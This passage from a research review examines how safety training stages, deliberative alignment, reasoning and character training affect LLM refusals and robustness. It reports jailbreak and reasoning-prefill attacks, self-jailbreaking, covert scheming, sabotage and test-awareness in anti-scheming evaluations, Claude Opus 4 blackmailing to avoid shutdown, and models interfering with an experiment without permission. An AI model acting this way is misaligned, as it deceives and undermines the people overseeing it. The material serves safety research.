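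The longer RL run is the clearest case of a late stage changing safety a lot. Ettinger and colleagues continued the Think 32B run from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same RL data, and its safety score rose by 14.8 points. Refusals of disguised harmful requests nearly tripled, but the model then also refused about 8% of the harmless ones.

It is unclear why training without a safety category had this effect. About a fifth of the RL prompts were general chat, judged by a language model that may have preferred refusals to harmful answers. Some of these chat prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT data, which includes safety examples. If any of those examples remained after filtering, the judge would have compared the model's answers with a reference taken from a refusal. The run also had no KL penalty to limit how far the model changed. Whatever the explanation, the claim about Gemini does not hold for every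 pipeline. The measured gain from RL also depended on the length of training, since it was 3.5 points at 750 steps and 18.3 later in the run.

### Changing the data inside one stage

In the Gemini experiments, removing bad answers from the SFT data mostly failed to make the model safer. Google DeepMind picked out the 540 of its 10,000 prompts on which Gemini's or Olmo's answer involved role-play. Training on Olmo's answers to those prompts and Gemini's answers to the rest eliminated the blackmail, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. The same was true of date confusion and the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. The remaining Gemini answers apparently carried enough of each trait to sustain it, so the model needed examples of different behavior.

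Filtering can work if the examples to remove are chosen by a less obvious criterion. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces losses of safety back to individual training examples and compares several ways of removing examples from Tülu's SFT data. With the full data, the GCG attack succeeded against Qwen3 1.7B 47.7% of the time. Filtering with a language model as judge left the rate at 47.3%, and random removal raised it to 52.0%. Removing the examples identified by tracing lowered it to 37.0%. On Llama 3.2 1B, the tracing method lowered the rate from 38.0% to 30.3%. The training method was SFT in every case, so a safety score for the SFT stage depends heavily on which examples that stage contained.

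### Equal refusal, unequal loss

Pretraining can affect a model's safety in a way that no score after SFT shows. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or safety text. The safety text described harmful scenarios and contained unsafe draft answers with critiques and revisions. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on general preference data.

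After SFT, the web and safety copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. To see how much refusal the next stage removed, Lu and colleagues define erosion as

$$E_b(c) = R_b(\text{copy } c \text{ after SFT}) - R_b(\text{copy } c \text{ after later training})$$

where $R_b$ is the share of harmful requests in benchmark $b$ that the model refuses. A copy's protection is the web copy's erosion minus its own. On the harmful half of XSTest, for example, DPO cost the web copy 51.9 points of refusal and the safety copy 35.7, which gives a protection of 16.2 points. Subtracting the starting level is important because a model could otherwise look resistant just by having refused more before DPO.

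Across three benchmarks, the web copy lost 32.2 points under DPO and the safety copy lost 24.0. The safety copy also lost less under GRPO with a reward for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1. These results show that the depth of a model's safety under benign fine-tuning can depend on training that took place before the model learned to refuse. The smaller losses under GRPO don't show that RL is gentler than DPO as later training, because the two runs used different tasks and data.

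The safety text worked better when it came last. Copies trained on both safety text and filtered web text lost 2.6 points on AdvBench if the safety text came second and 12.7 if it came first. Content also mattered, since text about norms and model governance, including a model spec, gave no consistent protection even though it contained more explicit refusal language. This is a reason to be cautious about midtraining on constitutions, although the experiment measured only refusals.

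The benefit shrinks quickly as the final window becomes a smaller part of pretraining. It was 9.1 points when the window was 1% of earlier training, 3.0 at 0.1%, and about 0.5 at 0.01%, where the starting checkpoint had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. A developer would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1% for such a model, and nobody has tested whether the effect would return at that scale. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference between the two copies in how harmful their outputs were. The surviving effect was therefore a broad tendency to refuse, which is narrower than safety.

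Olmo 3's midtraining is a final window of this relative size. It uses 100 billion tokens after up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, or about 1.7%. Of those 100 billion tokens, 1.1 billion come from Tülu 3's SFT data, so an Olmo 3 base model has already seen examples of an assistant's answers before SFT begins. Because a "pretrained" model may already have learned some assistant behavior, the missing baseline in the Gemini experiment is harder to guess.

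### From stages to methods

Comparing the gains from each stage favors SFT because it usually comes first, when the model rarely refuses and has the most room to improve. Olmo's 32B Instruct model scored 92.1 after SFT, so no later stage could have added more than 7.9 points. Reversing the order would not make the comparison fair, because a base model would produce few refusals for RL to reward. A stage's gain therefore measures what a method added to a particular model with particular data, and the same method could add much more or less with a different model or different data.

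None of these comparisons measured how well the safety at each stage holds up under harmful fine-tuning or prefilling. Guo and colleagues' models had perfect safety scores but lost most of their safety after benign fine-tuning, so we can't tell from equal scores whether SFT-only or production Gemini has deeper safety. Researchers could compare the stages directly by fine-tuning the public SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 on the same harmful data and measuring how much safety each loses, as Lu and colleagues did for pretraining. This would show whether later stages make refusals harder to remove, but the RL checkpoint would still carry the effects of SFT and DPO.

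## Does teaching a model to reason about safety make that safety harder to break?

Training a model to reason about safety helps it refuse disguised and unfamiliar requests, at least if the model already reasons before it answers. It is less certain whether that safety also withstands prefilling or later fine-tuning. Reasoning can even weaken refusals. Models trained to reason about mathematics or code often write a justification for answering requests they used to refuse.

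### Learning the rules, then working without them

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which the company used for o1 and its other early reasoning models. The method addresses two weaknesses of ordinary safety training, which requires the model to answer at once and to infer the rules from examples alone. The training has four steps.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
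2. The model receives safety-related prompts along with the parts of the safety specification that apply to them. It writes reasoning that cites the specification, followed by an answer. A reward model that also sees the specification scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and trains the model by SFT on the reasoning and answers that remain.
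4. The model then goes through RL, in which it samples new answers and the same reward model, still with access to the specification, scores them.

The third step is what puts the rules into the weights. If $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the specification, $c$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x), \qquad (c, y) \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, s)$$

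The examples come from a model that had access to the specification $s$, but the model in training is given only the prompt $x$. To assign high probability to the reasoning in the examples, it has to learn what the specification contains and when each part applies. Older constitutional training uses its constitution only to decide which answers are good, so the model never learns the text.

OpenAI uses the reward model to grade the reasoning when selecting SFT examples, but not during RL. Scott Alexander explains in the blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* that grading the reasoning throughout training might teach a capable model to write reasoning that earns a good grade, whatever actually determines its answer. He compares this to a school assignment in which pupils had to write about how they did their homework, and all described the diligent research their teacher wanted to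 read about.

OpenAI says the method generalizes strongly to safety scenarios outside the training distribution. In its main example, a user encodes a harmful request in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, notes that the user is trying to get around the policy, and refuses. o1 resisted more attacks than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of about 300 harmful requests that researchers often combine with jailbreaks. It also refused fewer harmless requests on XSTest.

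Those models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of o1's lead came from deliberative alignment. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objects that people designed the jailbreaks against models that do not reason this way. A model may easily resist an attack that was absent from its training data because nobody has yet adapted the attack to its reasoning.

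### Open versions of the method

OpenAI did not release its data, so other researchers built their own. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write five responses to each. It kept a prompt only if Llama Guard, Meta's harmful-content classifier, judged all five responses safe, and then picked one of them at random, which left 40,000 examples. The model that wrote the responses saw no safety policy. The filter also removed every prompt for which any response was judged unsafe, and those were probably the most useful prompts to learn from.

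*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) followed OpenAI's method more closely. The researchers collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm, and the researchers wrote a policy for each category. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each request with the matching policy in its prompt. GPT-4o graded the results on safety, use of the relevant rules and quality of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000, balanced across categories and sources.

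Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were trained on each dataset with SFT and no RL. The table gives the average share of safe answers across four benchmarks, including WildJailbreak.

| Training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1 method, 1,000 lower-graded examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
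| STAR-1, 1,000 top-graded examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Training on forty times as much SafeChain data added only 4 or 5 points, while training on better-graded examples from the STAR-1 pool added 9 to 14. Most of the gain from STAR-1 is under mild distribution shift, since the test requests are new but nobody adapted them to the trained models. Training on STAR-1 also made models refuse more harmless requests. Two STAR-1 models answered only 68.9% of harmless XSTest requests on average. Adding up to 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data raised this to 78.1% but lowered the safety average from 94.0% to 90.3%.

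Wang and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning in the examples mattered. They trained six models on both the original STAR-1 and a version without the reasoning, which kept only the requests and final answers.

| Starting model | Before | STAR-1 with reasoning | STAR-1, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
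| Distilled Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B Instruct | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The first three models already reason before they answer, and safety reasoning improved their results by 5 to 36 points. The Instruct models, which normally answer directly, did slightly better without it, and on WildJailbreak's disguised requests the Llama model did much better without it, at 99.6% against 87.2%. Safety reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by correcting a weakness that reasoning models have and ordinary chat models don't. A thousand examples may also be too few to teach a chat model to reason well. TARS, which added RL, did better with reasoning than without it.

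One of Jiang and colleagues' results seems contradictory. Training the distilled Qwen 7B on the SafeChain prompts with short, reasoning-free answers from GPT-3.5 raised its share of safe answers on StrongREJECT from 36.4% to 95.2%, while training it on SafeChain itself raised the share to only 53.4%. But the short answers also cut the model's score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 39.3% to 14.5%. The 40,000 direct answers may have taught the model to stop reasoning, which would explain both changes. Wang and colleagues' 1,000 direct answers may have been too few to have this effect.

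### Safe on one try, unsafe on the next

This training can make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but the model may still refuse a request in one sample and comply in the next. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small instruction-tuned models on reasoning from seven teacher models, first by SFT and then with GRPO. Many of the requests that got a harmful answer on a single try got safe answers in more than half of eight samples.

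Repeated sampling matters because a user can ask again. Jiang and colleagues tested the full DeepSeek-R1, before any SafeChain training, on 60 StrongREJECT requests. They found that 93.7% of its individual answers were safe, but only 78.3% of the requests got five safe answers in five tries. Models with ordinary refusal training show a similar gap. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that these models become much safer against unfamiliar jailbreaks when researchers sample several answers and keep the best. It concludes that the models have the necessary safety knowledge but don't apply it consistently, and proposes reasoning training as a remedy. Pathmanathan and Huang's results suggest that such training only partly solves the problem.

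The researchers trace the remaining harmful answers to the student model as it was before safety training. The trained model's token probabilities had a smaller KL divergence from the original student's on harmful answers than on safe ones, and its internal activations at the last token were also closer to the original's. Choosing the one of eight answers whose activations were least similar to the original's produced a relative reduction in attack success rate of 28% to 35% across three benchmarks after SFT, and of 22% to 48% after RL. After SFT, this selection also lowered scores on school mathematics by about 8% and on general knowledge by about 11%.

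Similarity to the original students is a useful warning signal, but weaker evidence of where the harmful answers come from. Safe answers in this setup contain several paragraphs of reasoning about policy, which the original students never wrote, so they would differ more from the original students' answers wherever the harmful ones came from. The original students were also instruction-tuned models with some safety training, so similarity to them does not by itself imply harm.

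Larger teachers wrote safer examples but, unexpectedly, their students were not consistently safer. The smallest teacher, a 1.5B model, seriously damaged general ability. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost about half its score on general benchmarks after learning from it.

### Training against covert behavior

The largest test of how far deliberative alignment generalizes looked at deceptive behavior by agents rather than responses to harmful requests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran it with OpenAI. They described it in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The researchers measured it through covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to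 its task.

They wrote a short specification whose main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, share its reasoning with people, and refuse and escalate when it can't comply. They then applied deliberative alignment to o3 and o4-mini in a narrow set of environments that gave the model an incentive to break a rule in secret. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* that they started from the production models, which had already had a lot of alignment training.

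The test set contained 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently, and they covered behavior that the training did not, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance.

| Share of test samples | o3, before → after | o4-mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| With a covert action | 13.0% → 0.4% | 8.7% → 0.3% |
| With reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% → 4.5% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

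This is a roughly thirtyfold reduction under distribution shift. The second row complicates this result, because a model may behave well only because it recognizes a test. The researchers checked this by editing o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they inserted such remarks.

The models' explicit mentions of being tested can't explain all of the improvement. Even if every sample in which the trained o3 mentions a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, its rate of covert actions would be 4.9%, still well below the 13% before training. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. But a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, and the calculation doesn't limit how much of the improvement could come from that.

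On conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller effect. OpenAI says it does not fully understand why and names the model's awareness of being tested as one possible factor. The two measurements used different methods, which may also explain part of the gap.

The researchers then tested whether anti-scheming training could override a goal the model already had. They first trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, which also made it more prone to covert actions unrelated to sabotage. Anti-scheming training suppressed most of this behavior, but further probing still found cases where the model broke the rules in favor of the hidden goal. The model also did not try to resist the training, though a more capable model with such a goal might.

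After further training on ordinary capabilities such as coding, an anti-scheming version of o4-mini saw its rate of covert actions rise from 0.3% to 0.8%, so it kept about 94% of the reduction from its anti-scheming training. Apollo Research noticed that the model had begun to treat the rules slightly more as suggestions. The result is the best available evidence that safety from deliberative alignment withstands benign fine-tuning. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found large losses in refusals after just 100 ordinary examples.

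The result is limited evidence about reasoning because no comparison model learned the same behavior without a specification to reason about. The persistence may come instead from the scale of OpenAI's training or from the kind of behavior. Capability training can also make models better at recognizing tests. In a separate RL run at OpenAI with no safety training, the share of samples that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. If the same thing happened to o4-mini, the 0.8% may understate how much the training's effect had weakened.

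### When someone else starts the reasoning

A reasoning model writes its reasoning and then its answer, and an outsider can write the start of either one. Prefilling the answer and leaving the reasoning empty skips the stage that reasoning-based training mostly shapes. The benchmarks for SafeChain and STAR-1 don't cover this case, because they change only the request.

Jiang and colleagues controlled the reasoning of the distilled DeepSeek models before any further safety training. In one condition, they inserted an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer at once. In another, they inserted a single sentence to the effect that the request needed little thought. In a third, they made the model keep reasoning whenever it tried to stop. The table shows the share of safe answers.

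| Model and benchmark | Normal reasoning | Empty | One sentence | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, StrongREJECT | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 70B, StrongREJECT | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

These models could refuse nearly every plainly harmful request, and when they failed to, the cause was usually what they wrote before answering. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning. Its safety score on questions about deception was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. But extended reasoning was safer than normal reasoning in every comparison. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra length gives the model room to reconsider.

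None of those insertions was harmful, and the evidence is less favorable for ones that are. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) reports that flawed premises in the reasoning easily bias reasoning models, and it introduces a training method, RECAP, to correct this. During online RL, the researchers begin some of the model's reasoning with text from another model that has weak safety training. The model can earn a high reward only by abandoning that line of thought and ending with a safe answer. For harmless requests, they insert overly cautious reasoning, which the model must overcome to help the user. The model still recovers from flawed reasoning in normal use, when nobody supplies the opening.

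RECAP applies the idea behind Qi and colleagues' recovery examples to reasoning and RL. It also restores the training signal that GRPO loses once a model is almost always safe. If such a model recovers from half of the harmful openings, seven in eight groups of four answers will contain both successes and failures, giving GRPO differences in reward to learn from.

Attackers have also begun to target the reasoning itself. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) cites several attacks that exploit it and notes that models trained to reason about safety remain vulnerable. One of the cited studies (Kuo and colleagues, 2025) tested o1 and o3, the models that deliberative alignment was meant to protect. TARS was more robust when GCG forced a compliant opening into its reasoning, but that attack was not designed to make the rest of the reasoning persuasive.

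### Reasoning a way out of a refusal

A model can also supply the flawed premise itself, as Ren and colleagues' models did after training on mathematics. Yong and Bach call it self-jailbreaking when a model reasons its way out of refusing without any encouragement from the user. Asked for help with a theft, for example, it may assume that the user is a security professional testing defenses. Other models conclude that the question is hypothetical or that a legal exception applies.

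Yong and Bach studied nine models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that had learned to reason about mathematics, science or code. Some had learned by SFT, some by RL and one by both. Their ASR on StrongREJECT rose from below 5% before the reasoning training to between 60% and 95% after it, even though the training data was harmless. One model, s1.1-7B, lost its safety after training on only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the typical excuses in that data.

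Parts of the setup may have raised these figures. The judge rated harm from 1 to 5 and the threshold for a successful attack was only 2, so some of the answers counted as successes may have been only mildly harmful. The 500-token limit on reasoning may also have cut models off before they could reconsider. Self-jailbreaking accounted for only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers.

The models could still recognize harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models directly whether StrongREJECT requests were safe, those models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about chat models after benign fine-tuning.

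Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses cause the compliance or only accompany it. They stopped s1.1-7B at sentences that contained an excuse and had it rewrite them until the excuse was gone. They scored the model's activations along two directions, one associated with complying and one with representing a request as harmful. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harm score by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed each by 0.2 or less. Strengthening the harm direction after an excuse also restored many refusals. The excuses therefore seem to affect what the model does next.

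A small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its original chat model, adding 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 reasoning examples. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was just as good at mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe responses, the reasoning still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

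This result is useful to developers, but it doesn't quite show that safety reasoning is hard to remove. The 50 examples were part of the same training run, so no later training could have erased their effect. The main experiment also didn't try 50 plain refusals, and in Guo and colleagues' chat models, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning. To test depth, one would train a reasoning model on STAR-1 and then on mathematics. Harmful fine-tuning of such a model would be a harder test, but none of these studies tried it.

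### A second chance to refuse, or a new place to fail

Reasoning gives a model an extra opportunity to notice that it should refuse, and an extra opportunity to talk itself into complying. Which effect is larger depends on three probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that the reasoning turns unsafe, $r$ the probability that the model then recovers and gives a safe answer, and $q$ the probability that safe reasoning ends in an unsafe answer anyway. Then

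$$\text{ASR} = p(1-r) + (1-p)\,q$$

We can estimate all three for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions from Jiang and colleagues' data, because they ran Llama Guard on the reasoning and the answers separately.

| Benchmark | Unsafe reasoning ($p$) | Recovery ($r$) | Unsafe answer after safe reasoning ($q$) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 57% | 39% | 4% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak | 45% | 18% | 12% | 43% |

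Reasoning does give a model a second chance to refuse, but these models seldom used it on disguised requests. The distilled models answered only 0.3% to 4.8% of StrongREJECT requests unsafely when their reasoning was left empty. For models like these, which learned to reason without learning to reason about safety, the added risk of failing during reasoning matters far more than the second chance to refuse.

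Safety training can change either $p$ or $r$. STAR-1's examples show reasoning that goes straight to the relevant rule, so they should mainly lower $p$. Lowering $p$ is enough for ordinary requests and many disguised ones. But when an attacker writes the start of the reasoning, $p$ is close to 1 regardless of training, and ASR becomes roughly $1-r$. With the recovery rates in the table, ASR would be 61% and 82%, assuming that a model recovers from planted text about as often as from its own. RECAP trains $r$ directly. Yong and Bach's 50 examples apparently raised $r$ too, since many of the safe responses recovered from an excuse.

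The formula counts only final answers, although users of DeepSeek-R1 can also read the reasoning. On StrongREJECT, 22% of responses gave a safe answer after unsafe reasoning, and counting them as failures would raise the failure rate from 37% to 59%.

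## How far do values taught through principles and character carry?

Deliberative alignment teaches a model rules that it recalls while it reasons. Training on principles and character aims more broadly to give the model values that also guide it where no rule applies. The strongest evidence that this works comes from Anthropic, where training on a small set of conversations about users' ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated Claude's blackmail in simulated office work. Nearly all the evidence is about distribution shift, though. It's also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the principles themselves, because the datasets that taught them best were also the most carefully written.

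### From judging answers to shaping a character

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) introduced constitutional training as a way to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The model learned first by SFT on its own revised answers, then by online RL with a reward based on a model's choices between answers.

The principles in their constitution mostly concerned the content of an answer. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, wrote constitutions of a different kind, each with about ten first-person statements that describe a character. They wrote eleven, including a humorous, a sarcastic, a loving and a deliberately malicious one. They then trained three small instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on each constitution in two stages:

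1. DPO toward a teacher. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts with the constitution in its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). Its answers are the preferred ones, and the student's own answers, written without the constitution, are the rejected ones.
2. SFT on the model's own reflections. The student writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as a biography covering its beliefs and values, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trains on all of them, so the data at this stage are on-policy.

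To test whether a character was more than role-play, Maiya and colleagues told the models in eight ways to drop any act and answer naturally. A classifier guessed from each answer which of the eleven characters the model had been given. Models with the constitution only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering preserved the character well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained characters were the easiest to recognize on average, and training on reflections made them more recognizable than DPO alone did.

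Reflections also helped in a test that resembles prefilling. The original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". On Qwen, the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 after DPO alone and 0.86 after both stages; on Llama, it was 0.79 and 0.95. But these tests measure whether a manner of speaking persists. A model that stays sarcastic under pressure may still comply with a harmful request, and the tests didn't cover refusals or later fine-tuning.

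Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, compared character training with SFT and DPO from the same starting models. They wanted a moderate dislike of risk. The model should take a sure \$40 over a coin flip for \$100, but prefer a 75% chance of \$600 to a sure \$5. They described this preference in a constitution $s$ and trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to minimize

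$$\text{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, s)\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The student writes the answers, and training moves its probabilities toward those the same model would give with the constitution in view. The SFT and DPO models learned instead from worked answers to multiple-choice gambles.

Character training was competitive on the multiple-choice gambles even though its training data contained none. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task or requiring a tool call. The best character-trained Qwen models still chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, while the SFT and DPO models did so 46% to 57% of the time. On Gemma, SFT and DPO did as well as character training or better. The character-training figures for Qwen are also for the best of twelve constitutions.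 Only the character-trained models learned from their own answers, so this on-policy data could explain part of their lead.

### Near-copies of the test, and advice for users

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions as agents in fictional scenarios. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so when the model acted as an agent, it drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

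They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 by SFT on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

| Training data | Size | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, safe answers | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, safe answers with ethical reasons | about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| Near-copies, safe answers with ethical reasons | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
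| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3M tokens | about 1% |

The data in the second row had little effect, even though every answer shows an AI declining a temptation very similar to the one in the test. Claude wrote the answers and a language model filtered out the unsafe ones, so most of what remained was probably what Claude was already inclined to write. For the next row, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote its answers, such as to think about its role and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. These answers discussed the ethics of the situation as well as avoiding the harmful action. "Reasons" here means explanations in the visible answer, since none of these datasets used hidden reasoning.

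In the advice data, the person faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. In one example, a security architect at a power company asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the grid without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority. Claude faces no threat in the conversation and has nothing to sabotage.

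Training on the advice data worked as well as training on 28 times as many tokens of near-copies of the test, and it worked better on a broader automated assessment that resembled neither dataset. Training on near-copies can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such data, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison on Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

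The success of the advice data depended on rewriting the answers, so its topic did not explain the result. Claude produced the data by writing a user's question based on part of the constitution, rewriting the question, answering it under instructions to follow the constitution, and rewriting the answer with the relevant passage in view. When Claude did not rewrite the answers, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training. It was 2%, within the margin of error, when Claude skipped rewriting the questions instead.

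### Documents, stories and RL

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) is a detailed description of the values and behavior that the company intends for Claude. To teach Claude its constitution directly, Kutasov and colleagues used SDF. Claude wrote imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the document, and also stories about AIs that behave well. The base model trained on these texts and then on ordinary chats. With a large, well-made set of texts, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the texts were not about blackmail. (The starting rate is higher than 22% because the model had not been through Claude's full training and because the figure covers blackmail alone.)

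The stories describe how a character thinks and feels as well as what it does. Many show an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a hard conversation. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

Models remembered the constitution less well when the documents were rewritten as chats with the same content. One possible explanation is that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat full of new claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, so the documents affected behavior as well as recall. However, the models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves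 believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

To see whether the benefit lasts through RL, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model:

- SFT on generic chats and agent tasks
- constitutional documents, then the same generic SFT
- constitutional documents, then high-quality SFT on harmlessness
- constitutional documents, then SFT on questions about the model's own values

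All four then went through RL on harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues found that the versions that started better aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding bad behavior and in showing good behavior. The conditions favored this persistence, because the RL rewarded much the same behavior that the constitution prescribes. The result doesn't show what happens under RL that rewards breaking the constitution, the kind Khursheed and colleagues used.

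In a separate RL experiment, most training environments contained only a harmful request in a chat. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of these environments without changing the requests. Although the tools were never useful, the model improved somewhat faster on the agent scenarios. The researchers describe the effect as substantial in their summary, but as small but significant in the detailed results. Since tools and system prompts changed together, either could be responsible.

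Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They also note that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, can't fully explain why the documents work, and tested only some of the ways a model could misbehave. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the original test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on near-copies of it, and models pretrained after Anthropic published the test may recognize it.

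New scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) show the limited coverage more concretely. One placed models in a fictional AI lab that planned to run an experiment the model had objected to. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The Claude models always told the team what they had done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did too, so this honesty can't be credited to Anthropic's training in particular. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers searched for scenarios that would cause trouble, partly by testing them on Opus 4.5.

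### The same examples, different values

Example answers often fit more than one value, which may be why it helps to train on documents that explain the intended one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then fine-tuned both on identical chats in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a belief in affordable things, and the second's by a fondness for America. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

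This doesn't quite establish that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese, because documents about liking America could make a model more pro-American by themselves. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two effects. If $T$ measures how strongly a model expresses the value, the effect of combining documents with cheese examples is

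$$I = T(\text{both}) - T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

A positive $I$ means that the combination had a larger effect than the two parts added together. Across six models and both values, $I$ was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. On Llama, the model from the original experiment, $I$ was 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent, but they trained only one model per condition, so some of the inconsistency could be noise.

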